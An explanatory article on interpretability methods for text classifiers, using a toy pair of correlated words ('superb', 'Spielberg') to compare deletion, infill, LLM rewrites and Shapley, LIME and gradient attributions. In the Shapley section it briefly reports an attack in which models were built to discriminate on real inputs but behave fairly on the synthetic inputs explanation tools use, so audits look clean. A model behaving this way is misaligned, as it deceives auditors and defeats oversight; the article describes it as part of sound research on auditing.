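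A larger fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that a text is odder, though Hase and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. If the language model fills a gap in a positive review with "dull", the new text may read well, and a good classifier should change its answer. The test is therefore fairer to the four methods that only remove words.

Their remedy, *counterfactual training*, is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as full ones. Each training batch also includes copies of the examples that keep only 5 to 50% of the tokens, with the original labels. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets, but improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the editing methods. It also changed the explanations found by searching for the few words that best preserved a prediction. On SNLI, ordinary classifiers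 were an average of 1.7 points more confident on these fragments than on the full text, while classifiers given counterfactual training were 14.2 points less confident.

If we want to know which of two correlated words an existing classifier uses, this remedy may create the reliance we are testing for. Suppose the classifier depends only on "superb", and we train it further on copies of positive reviews with "superb" removed but "Spielberg" and the positive label kept. It can fit those copies only by starting to use "Spielberg".

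### When the context brings the word back

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) avoids odd texts by filling the gap with real words. BERT estimates how likely each word w in its vocabulary is to appear in position i, given all the other words x₋ᵢ. The method runs the classifier with each sufficiently likely candidate in that position and takes a weighted average of the outputs:

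p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(y | w, x₋ᵢ) × p(w | x₋ᵢ).

The word's score depends on how much the original output differs from this average.

The problem is that the rest of the text often gives the missing word away. A language model that had learned the proportions of the invented collection would put "superb" back in 80% of the reviews that name Spielberg. M1's average output would then be 0.68, the same as its mean for existing reviews with the name, so removing the adjective would seem to lower the output by only 0.12, although M1 depends on nothing else. If we instead draw the replacement from the whole collection, ignoring the context, "superb" comes back half the time:

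| Drop after replacing "superb" in a review with both words | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| With a draw from the whole collection | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| With a draw that depends on the context | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The score in the last row also falls as a word becomes easier to predict from its context, even if the classifier relies on it just as much. In a review without Spielberg's name, the language model would propose "superb" only 20% of the time, and M1's drop would be 0.48 instead of 0.12.

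As long as we replace only one word, this leakage can hide reliance but can't create it. M2 gets 0 for "superb" in every row because the name is still there. However, researchers often test an explanation by keeping the words in it and replacing the rest. If we keep only "Spielberg" and have a language model fill in the other words, M1's mean output is 0.68, compared with 0.2 if we delete them. The name then looks almost sufficient for a positive output, although M1 ignores it.

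We can reduce the leakage by rejecting replacements that carry the same information as the original word. If we leave out every draw that returns "superb", M1's drop is 0.6 again. In real text we would also have to reject "brilliant" and "masterly", which takes judgement. Choosing what to reject is even harder for a name, because a classifier might respond the same way to any famous director.

It is unclear how much leakage matters in practice. In tests by Hase and colleagues, leakage should have preserved accuracy, but filling the gaps lowered accuracy more than other edits did. Those tests removed at least a fifth of the text at random, so the language model had much less informative context than it would have with only one word missing.

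### How the edit can reverse the verdict

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares deletion with *retrieval infill*, which doesn't use the context. It replaces tokens with others sampled from different texts in the dataset, after excluding tokens that indicate a label. This preserves the text's length but not its grammar. In the paper's example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an".

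Basu and Chakraborty use both edits to test explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each explanation ranks the tokens in a text by importance, using either the network's attention weights or its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's representation. They keep the top 20% of tokens, delete or replace the others, and measure how much of the original prediction remains, then repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and they count a rate above 55% as evidence in its favour. The random sets serve as a baseline because deleting most of a text lowers the output whichever tokens remain.

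For the review that describes a film's qualities as "gorgeous" and "seductive", the model's score for "positive" was 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The score was 0.72 when everything except the two adjectives was deleted, and 0.61 when the other words were replaced with random tokens. The adjectives therefore preserve 79% of the evidence for the prediction under deletion and 39% under random replacement. The win rates were 92% for deletion and 68% for random replacement.

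Attention explanations for the seven models on four datasets give 28 comparisons. In five of them, changing the edit moved the win rate across the 55% threshold. The table lists these five and one case of close agreement. (e-SNLI is a version of SNLI with human explanations, and AG News is a collection of news items sorted by topic.)

| Model and dataset | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with retrieval infill |
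|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The gap of almost 44 points for Llama 3.2 is far too large to be sampling error, since the 95% confidence interval for the deletion figure is 82.1 to 90.7%. It isn't typical, however. Basu and Chakraborty highlight several comparisons on short texts in which deletion gave a win rate 8 to 44 points higher, but the median gap over all 21 short-text comparisons was 1.7 points. The mean was 4.6 points, or 2.7 without Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Other choices, such as the wording of the instructions, can matter more. When they reworded the instructions given to GPT-2 on SST-2, the win rate for attention ranged from 43 to 73%.

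On the long reviews in IMDB, retrieval infill gave the *higher* win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely. Retrieval infill can also distort the results, because the borrowed tokens may contain evidence for a different answer. This can't fully explain the results for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate of the gradient explanation was 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with infill. Nobody knows which words Llama 3.2 used, so the experiment can't show which edit led to the correct assessment of attention.

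The good results for masking may not extend to models like GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, did not learn to predict words hidden behind a mask symbol. In the study, attention explanations for GPT-2 on 100 sentences from SST-2 had a win rate of 60% with deletion and only 13% with either of two placeholder symbols.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two edits and treating a disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, but two edits can agree and both miss a classifier's reliance on a word. All three ways of replacing "superb" fail to detect M4's reliance on it, for example, so a second kind of edit is no substitute for the fourth cell of the two-by-two design.

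### What else a rewrite changes

Changing a concept that many words can express, such as praise, usually requires rewriting the text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to make negative film reviews positive. One review mocked anyone who called the casting "superb", and the rewrite replaced that word with "uninspired". This was a reasonable way to reverse the verdict, but it shows that changing a text's sentiment is a different intervention from changing one sentiment word.

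Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* that if a language model makes a post angrier, comparing the two versions gives the effect of that transformation. This equals the effect of anger only if the language model changes only the anger. They advise researchers to check this for each kind of rewrite, for example with human annotators.

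One remedy is to reject rewrites that change too much. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, give a language model a list of concepts and ask it to change one of them. The same model then annotates the new text, recording which of the possible answers the text supports for each concept. They accept the rewrite only if the target concept has changed as requested and no more than one or two others have changed. Otherwise they tell the model what went wrong and let it try again, up to five times.

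In their worked example, the task is to judge whether a papaya is tasty. The starting text is "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya", and the model replaces "mushy" with "firm". Softness now counts in favour of "tasty" and colour still does, so the rewrite passes. Each accepted text becomes the starting point for the next edit. (UNMASK's loop checks the correct label instead of a list of other concepts.)

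Allowing even one extra change is too lenient for telling two correlated words apart. If the list consisted of "names Spielberg" and "contains superb", the check would accept a rewrite that removed both, which is the same problem as UNMASK's joint removals. The extra change is also likely to involve a correlated concept, since a language model predicts that correlated concepts will change together. The tolerance makes more sense for its original purpose of collecting texts with many combinations of concepts and inferring a causal graph from them. Some of those concepts could hardly change alone, such as "enjoyment", "recommendation" and "overall quality", which were all on one model's list for film reviews.

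This kind of check also misses changes to anything that isn't on the list. In another of their examples, the model has to remove sensitivity to light from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". The suggested result is "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which adds when the headache began. The check won't detect this addition unless duration is one of the concepts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the same language model writes, annotates and judges the rewrites, so its mistakes can pass from one step to the next.

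### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that rewrites have side effects and try to make them cancel. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it, but the method works for any program that turns a text into a number. Let f(y) be the output for text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the property in question. For a text that has the property, the obvious estimate of its effect is

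f(y) − f(Re(y, 0)).

This compares a person's text with a language model's text, so it includes the effect of everything the language model habitually changes. The *double-rewrite estimator* instead rewrites the text a second time to restore the property:

f(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − f(Re(y, 0)).

For a text without the property, the estimate is f(Re(y, 1)) − f(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). The language model has now written both texts in each comparison. Averaging the estimates over all the texts gives the average effect.

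One of their tests measures how much an initial vowel affects a reward model's score for a film review. Presumably it should have no effect. They added typing errors only to reviews that start with a vowel. A review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some", as instructed, but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening "It was" and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore puts the effect of the initial vowel at −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.

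The method is unbiased under two assumptions. First, the side effects must follow the same distribution whether the rewrite adds the property or removes it. GPT-4o, for instance, must be as likely to correct spelling when it adds the property as when it removes it. Second, the output must be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the target property and features that rewriting never alters, and one that depends on features it may alter. The second part then has the same average on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites *can* give the right answer.

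To see what happens when an assumption fails, take a review with both words and ask a language model to remove "Spielberg" and nothing else. Suppose first that it removes "superb" whenever it rewrites anything, because it dislikes strong language. The review loses both words in the first rewrite and gets only the name back in the second. Now suppose instead that it has learned the correlation between the words, so that "superb" disappears with the name and returns with it:

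| Estimated effect of "Spielberg" | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True direct effect in this review | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| One rewrite, with either habit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two rewrites, "superb" always goes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Two rewrites, "superb" goes and returns with the name | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the first habit, the second rewrite corrects the estimates for M1 and M3. M4 violates the additivity assumption, and its estimate of 0.6 is the name's effect in a review without "superb". This is still a direct effect, but it applies to the kind of text that the language model writes. With the second habit, rewriting twice doesn't help, because the method removes a rewriter's general habits, such as correcting spelling, but keeps any side effect that follows the correlation we are trying to break.

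The experiments mostly tested general rewriting habits. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors to the reviews that start with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they measured how a review's length affects a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using sets of about 9,000 IMDB reviews. The share of long reviews among the positive ones rose from 50% in the first set to 100% in the last, which had no short positive or long negative reviews. Without that overlap, only edited texts can separate length from sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero throughout, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

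The true effect of length isn't known here, but it should not depend on which reviews are in the sample, so the stable estimate is more credible. The method is also affordable, since rewriting 25,000 IMDB reviews twice cost about $60.

A second rewrite can introduce a new error if the property is poorly defined for the original text. In one collection of conversations, a response called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, but the dataset labelled the response negative. The positive rewrite called the soup "wonderful" and the second rewrite called it "disappointing". The reward model scored the original 0.100, the positive rewrite 0.102 and the second rewrite 0.051. The estimated effect is about 0.002 with a single rewrite and 0.052 with a double rewrite, mainly because the second rewrite is far more negative than the original.

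### Choosing an edit and checking it

If the question is about one particular word, a substitution is usually better than a rewrite, because a simple program can confirm that every other word is the same. The following procedure uses "superb" and "Spielberg" as the example:

1. Decide what the alternative to each word is, and choose several substitutes of the same grammatical type before looking at any outputs. For "superb" these might be "recognizable", "typical" and "unhurried". For "Spielberg" they might be surnames that the classifier is unlikely to associate with films.
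2. If a language model proposes the substitutes, hide *both* words from it. It then can't use the name to guess the adjective, or the adjective to guess the name. Reject any proposal that means much the same as the original word.
3. Run the classifier on all four cells of the two-by-two design, with substitutions in place of deletions.
4. Swap one neutral substitute for another. If the output changes about as much as it did when "superb" went, the first result may be due to the choice of substitute.
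5. Repeat the test with a different edit, such as deletion, or the mask symbol if the network saw one in training. Delete or mask some unimportant words as well, to find out how much the output changes merely because the text is incomplete.
6. If a rewrite is unavoidable, rewrite twice and count how often the *other* word appears in the versions with and without the target. Suppose that "superb" occurs in 90% of the rewrites that name Spielberg and 70% of those that do not. For M1, this alone would produce a false effect of 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.12 for the name.

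The count in the last step should include synonyms of "superb", since a rewriter that drops "superb" along with the name may well drop "masterly" too. If the two shares differ, the simplest correction is to discard the pairs in which the praise changed and average over the rest. The remaining pairs are fewer and may not be typical of the whole collection, so the result describes the classifier's reliance on the name only for reviews like those.

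## What do attribution scores report when words are correlated?

Many tools explain a classifier's output by highlighting words according to their attribution scores, which are meant to measure how much each word contributed. A two-by-two test gives four outputs to compare, whereas an attribution method condenses them into one score per word. Computing these scores requires working out what the classifier would return if some of the words were unknown. A classifier can't run on unknown words, so the method has to fill the gaps. When words are correlated, how it fills them can determine whether a word that the classifier ignores gets a nonzero score.

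### Dividing one output between two words

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed in 1953 a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. For a classifier, the players are the words, and the payoff is the difference between the output for this review and the average output. We reveal the words one at a time, credit each with the change in the expected output when its turn comes, and average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the expected output when we know only the words in S, the Shapley value of "Spielberg" (A) in a text with two words is

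φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)].

With n words, each set S of words revealed earlier gets the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), this division is attractive because it is the only way to divide the whole payoff so that players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined.

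Take M1, which computes 0.2 + 0.6B, and a review with both words. The average output is 0.5 and the output for this review is 0.8, so there is 0.3 to divide. Once we know that the review contains "superb", M1's output is 0.8 whatever else it contains, so v(B) = 0.8. The difficulty is v(A). If we know only that the review names Spielberg, M1 still needs a value for "superb", and there are three common ways to supply one:

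- *Marginal* Shapley values draw it from all reviews, half of which contain the adjective, so v(A) = 0.5.
- *Conditional* Shapley values draw it from reviews that also name Spielberg, 80% of which contain the adjective, so v(A) = 0.68.
- *Causal* Shapley values draw it from the reviews people would write if somebody made them name Spielberg. If the name leads to the adjective, v(A) = 0.68. If the words only share a common cause, v(A) = 0.5.

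The table gives the resulting scores for all four models, with "Spielberg" first and "superb" second:

| Words filled in by | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal values | 0 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Conditional values | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Causal values, name leads to adjective | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.30 / 0 | 0.195 / 0.105 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
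| Causal values, common cause | 0 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

Conditional values give "Spielberg" 0.09 in M1, even though M1 has no term for the name. Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't break the rule that a player who never contributes gets nothing, because the rule applies to the game v and not to the classifier. Under conditional filling, learning that a review names Spielberg raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.68, so the name contributes to v. In their example, two binary features always agree and the model uses only one, but the unused feature gets exactly half the credit.

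Even the marginal score of 0.30 for "superb" is only half of M1's direct reliance on the word (0.6), because the score is measured relative to an average review and half of all reviews contain "superb".

### The causal graph behind a causal value

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues split each word's credit into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in output when we reveal the word but keep the distribution of the still-unknown words as it was. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution responds to the new word. Suppose the name leads to the adjective and the classifier is M1. Revealing the name first has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.18, and revealing it second has no effect, so its average score of 0.09 is entirely indirect. The score of 0.21 for "superb" is entirely direct. It averages the 0.30 that the adjective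 adds when revealed first and the 0.12 it adds when revealed second, after the name has made it partly expected. Marginal values have no indirect part, since revealing one word never changes the distribution of the others.

Heskes and colleagues then worked out the scores for a linear model that uses only one of two correlated features, under four causal graphs that all produce the same correlation. Three of the graphs match the three accounts of how reviewers choose their words. The fourth is a cycle in which each feature influences the other, and their example is obesity and sleep apnoea. Reviewers might produce such a cycle if they revised their drafts until the name and adjective suited each other.

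They also included *asymmetric* values, an idea of Frye, Feige and Rowat, which always reveal a cause before its effects instead of averaging over every order. With M1's numbers in their formulas, the scores for "Spielberg" and "superb" are:

| Causal graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name leads to adjective | 0 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.18 / 0.12 |
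| Adjective leads to name | 0 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0 / 0.30 | 0 / 0.30 | 0 / 0.30 |
| Common cause | 0 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0 / 0.30 |
| Each influences the other | 0 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.09 / 0.21 |

The marginal and conditional columns never change, because neither calculation uses the graph. Heskes and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional values are both special cases of causal values. Causal values equal marginal ones if common causes produce all the correlations, and conditional ones if all the features influence each other. So someone who computes conditional values without thinking about causes gets the same numbers as if they had assumed that all the correlated words influence each other.

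Heskes and colleagues base their argument against marginal values on research showing that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal in the circumstances. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and it predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012, and 6,241 for December 3. The temperature on both days was about 13 °C, which is cool for October and warm for December. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by the temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature.

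The same thing happens with reviews. If a review contains "superb" but doesn't name Spielberg, the word is more surprising, and conditional values raise its score in M1 from 0.21 to 0.39. The missing name gets −0.09. Causal values do the same if the name leads to the adjective. Marginal values give "superb" 0.30 in both reviews, and M1 likewise adds 0.6 for the word whether or not the name is there. The score of 0.39 may be more useful to somebody who wants to know how remarkable the word is.

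Another drawback of asymmetric values is that they can jump when we add a causal link of zero strength. Heskes and colleagues use a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is present. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If we declare that the first feature precedes the second but has no influence on it, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

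Causal values don't require a complete causal graph. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and decides whether the members of each group share a common cause or influence each other. This was manageable for the bike rentals because the long-term trend and the season come before the weather. It is much harder for a 200-word review. The order of the words on the page doesn't reveal their causal order, because a writer may decide on the closing verdict before writing the first sentence.

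### Explaining the model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right way to fill in missing features depends on the explanation's purpose. Using health records of 25,535 Americans, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body-mass index, so that feature's marginal value was zero. When they added it to the list of features to explain, conditional values gave it a substantial share and reduced the shares of the other features. They suggest this can help detect when a model may depend on a sensitive attribute through correlated features, even after someone has removed the attribute. They also note that a simple correlation analysis would reveal these correlated features.

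Chen and colleagues' second experiment concerns people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values than when it used conditional ones.

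This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when we set that feature to the average. Chen and colleagues explain the result the same way. The experiment is still useful because it shows that an applicant who follows conditional values may spend effort on a feature that the model never uses.

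The third experiment supports using conditional values. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to give weight to one feature in a correlated group and none to the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value, at every position in the list. If the Lasso gives weight to the wrong gene in a correlated pair, the right one has a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value.

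Suppose people label the invented reviews according to M1's probabilities, but the trained classifier is M2. Marginal values then assign zero to "superb", the word that affects the labels. Conditional values assign it 0.09, which puts it on the list but below "Spielberg" at 0.21. Because conditional values spread credit across correlated words, they make us less likely to miss the true cause, but they don't show which word it is.

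Chen and colleagues also got the same benefit more simply, by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that itself spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and computing marginal values for that model. The two approaches were about equally good at finding the genes, but estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while training the Elastic Net took seconds.

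### The case for each filling

Janzing and colleagues reject conditional values for explaining an algorithm because when we set one of its inputs by hand, the other inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution, as in marginal filling. Much of the literature therefore calls marginal values "interventional". The name is confusing because causal values also come from interventions, but on the world rather than on the algorithm's inputs.

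They supported the argument with experiments on linear models, in which the marginal scores were much closer to the correct scores than the conditional scores were. However, they defined the correct score as the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is the formula for the marginal score. The experiments show how much conditional scores can differ from the scores defined as correct, but they give no reason to accept that definition.

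*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) also argues that conditional filling treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it for correlated features. For M1, revealing the name first gives the name 0.18 and the adjective 0.12, as if the name led to the adjective. Revealing the adjective first gives the name 0 and the adjective 0.30, as if the adjective led to the name. The conditional values, 0.09 and 0.21, average these results and so combine two contradictory causal assumptions. The arithmetic is right, but the paper's conclusion follows only if we read the scores causally. The name's 0.09 is still a valid measure of how much the name helps us guess the output. However, an explanation tool that highlights "Spielberg" encourages users to read the score causally.

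Those who favour conditional values object mainly to the inputs that marginal filling creates. *Causal Shapley Values* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland argued in 2019 that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Chen and colleagues report another objection, from Frye and colleagues, that marginal values require the model's outputs for impossible inputs. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Such impossible inputs are less common in text, but a classifier's response to unnatural text can still be arbitrary.

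Kumar and colleagues consider the choice between conditional and marginal values a catch-22. In support of conditional values, they cite a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the unrealistic inputs generated by KernelSHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values. The explanations then looked fair. An auditor who relies on marginal values therefore depends on the model's behaviour on inputs it never has to handle in use.

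Conditional values require a model of how every set of features depends on every other, which with d features means 2^d distributions. They also change with the list of features, even if the classifier stays the same. Kumar and colleagues prove this by adding an exact duplicate of a feature. In reviews, the duplicate could be "Steven", if every reviewer who names the director writes "Steven Spielberg". If the name counts as one feature, it gets 0.09 in M1 and "superb" gets 0.21. If it counts as two, each word gets 0.06, so the name's total rises to 0.12 and "superb" falls to 0.18. Many language models split names into pieces, so the share of an unused name could depend on the number of pieces. Marginal values avoid this problem by giving zero to both parts of the name and 0.30 to "superb".

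A user can't tell from the software's name alone whether it computes conditional or marginal values. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP's published definition is conditional, but the program in effect computes marginal values because it assumes that features are independent. TreeSHAP, which is for models built from decision trees, has a conditional and a marginal version.

For finding out which word a classifier uses, unnatural inputs are a less serious problem than the 0.09 that conditional values give an unused name. Unnatural inputs are a practical problem that a careful choice of substitutes can reduce. Conditional values are supposed to give the unused name 0.09, so a better model of the correlations would only estimate that score more precisely.

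### Which input carries the name's information?

An auditor may still want both kinds of answer. If M1 ignores the name but its output can be predicted from the name, it helps to know which input is responsible. König and colleagues designed DEDACT for this purpose. It measures how inputs affect a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, rather than how much each input contributes to a single output.

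Suppose people label the reviews according to M1's probabilities, and we measure error as the squared difference between label and output. M1's mean error is 0.16. If we shuffle the values of "superb" among the reviews, the mean error rises to 0.34. This increase of 0.18 is the *direct importance* of "superb". Shuffling "Spielberg" doesn't change the error, so its direct importance is zero.

To measure the name's *associative importance*, we hide everything in the review except whether it names Spielberg. We then reconstruct the inputs, drawing "superb" 80% of the time if the name is there and 20% if it isn't. The error is about 0.275, compared with 0.34 if we know nothing, so the name's associative importance is 0.065.

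DEDACT adds two measures that connect these numbers:

- *AI via* splits up the associative importance of a piece of information by the input through which it enters the model. We reconstruct only one input from the name and leave the other random. All of the name's 0.065 enters M1 through the input for "superb" and none through the input for "Spielberg".
- *DI from* takes the direct importance of an input and finds how much of it another variable's information could supply. Of the 0.18 for "superb", knowing the name could supply 0.065, or 36%.

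One of the paper's simulations shows why this is useful. A model diagnoses prostate cancer from a biomarker and from how much a patient cycles. The historical labels it learns from are biased because doctors relied too heavily on PSA, a substance measured in the blood. The model never receives the PSA level, but cycling raises it, so the model uses cycling as a stand-in. Direct importance would show only that cycling matters, and associative importance would show only that PSA information enters the model. DEDACT showed that the PSA information entered through cycling and that cycling's importance came entirely from PSA, which suggests removing cycling from the model.

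The method doesn't need a causal graph, so it gives 0.065 for the name whatever we assume about how reviewers write. It therefore can't show whether naming Spielberg leads a reviewer to use the adjective. König and colleagues tested it only on simulated data with linear relationships, and they warn that the mixtures of real and reconstructed inputs can be unrealistic. For text, we would also need a good way to reconstruct the rest of a review from a single word.

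### Newer causal variants

Some recent methods estimate the causal graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking all variables and removes the links between those that are independent once it accounts for others. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each remaining link. The method then fills in unknown features according to the graph, multiplies each feature's credit by its estimated share of the total causal effect on the *target*, and rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

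The multiplication changes what the score measures. Ng and colleagues prove that a feature with no causal path to the target always gets zero, and they count this as an advantage. But if the labels follow M1's probabilities, the classifier is M2, and the adjective leads to the name, "Spielberg" has no causal path to the label. It gets 0 and "superb" gets 0.30, although M2 depends only on "Spielberg". These scores are sensible for someone looking for the causes of good reviews, but they get the classifier's reliance on the two words backwards. The PC algorithm also can't orient a link between two words from their correlation alone, so it could not have determined which word leads to the other.

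*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to Shapley values. In its example, a bank rejects all women and checks the credit scores only of men. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. Shapley-based tools tend to give her gender and her credit about equal weight, even though the bank never checked her credit. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have got her the loan. The paper's alternative, probabilistic causal impact, ranks gender above credit. It is based on what would have happened if Alice had been a man but, as in reality, had not failed a credit check.

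Alice's case has the same form as M4, where either word is enough for a high output. A bank that checked credit first, and gender only for people with good credit, would accept and reject the same applicants as Alice's bank. No method that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish the two banks. Urbaniak and colleagues can distinguish them because their method requires a causal model in which the credit check is a separate step. Similarly, a program might stop reading as soon as it finds "Spielberg" and look for "superb" only if the name is missing. Its outputs would be the same as M4's, so we would have to look inside it to find out whether it used "superb" in a review with both words.

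### LIME, occlusion and gradients

Some attribution methods don't use Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sorts the main families by five choices that users often don't see: what it means for a feature to be absent, what reference the text is compared with, what path leads from one to the other, which altered texts count as the text's neighbours, and what quantity a network passes back through its layers. The survey proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices along with the scores. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

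Four further methods are common for text:

- *Occlusion* deletes one word at a time, like leave-one-out.
- *LIME* deletes many random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs. A word's score is its coefficient in that formula.
- A *gradient* score measures how fast the output changes when we change the number that represents a word very slightly.
- *Integrated gradients* average the gradient along a straight path from a reference text to the actual one and multiply it by the distance travelled.

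The next table compares them for the review that contains both words, again listing "Spielberg" first. The reference text contains neither word, and LIME weights every combination of deletions equally. Gradients need a smooth formula, so for M4 we use 0.2 + 0.6(A + B − AB), which gives the same four outputs.

| Method | M1 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Gradient | 0 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 |
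| LIME | 0 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Shapley values, compared with the reference text | 0 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 / 0.30 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

Only conditional values give the unused name a score in M1. The other methods change one word without adjusting the other to match, so the correlation between the words doesn't affect the scores these methods give. This depends on how a method fills the gaps left by removed words, though. If a language model fills the gaps with words that fit the context, LIME's scores for M1 become 0.09 and 0.21, the same as the conditional values.

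*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that all gradient-based scores are associational and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This warning is fair for predicting what would happen if reviewers wrote differently, but it is misleading for direct reliance, because the gradient for an input that the classifier ignores is zero however strongly that input is correlated with others. A more serious limitation for text is that a slightly altered "superb" is usually not a word, so the gradient measures the classifier's response to inputs that no review contains.

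The columns for M3 and M4 show another limit. Either word alone is enough for M4, so occlusion and gradients miss its reliance on both. LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a reference text detect this reliance, but they give M4 the same scores as M3, which adds the two words' effects. No row therefore shows both that M4 uses the words and how it combines them, whereas the four outputs of the two-by-two design show both.

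### Reading a highlighted word

If a method fills gaps without regard to the correlation, a nonzero score means the output depends on the word in at least some of the altered texts. The score doesn't measure how far the output would fall without the word. In the table, LIME gives "superb" a score of 0.3 in M4, yet deleting it from the full review doesn't change the output.

A score of zero is weaker evidence. Occlusion gives both words zero in M4, and Shapley values can be zero because opposite effects cancel. For example, a model might return 0.2 for a review with neither word, 0.5 with only "Spielberg", 0.8 with only "superb" and 0.5 with both. Adding "Spielberg" raises the output by 0.3 when "superb" is absent and lowers it by 0.3 when "superb" is present, so its Shapley value is 0 when the baseline is a text with neither word.

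A nonzero conditional score means only that the word helps predict the output. The classifier may use the word itself or something that usually accompanies it.

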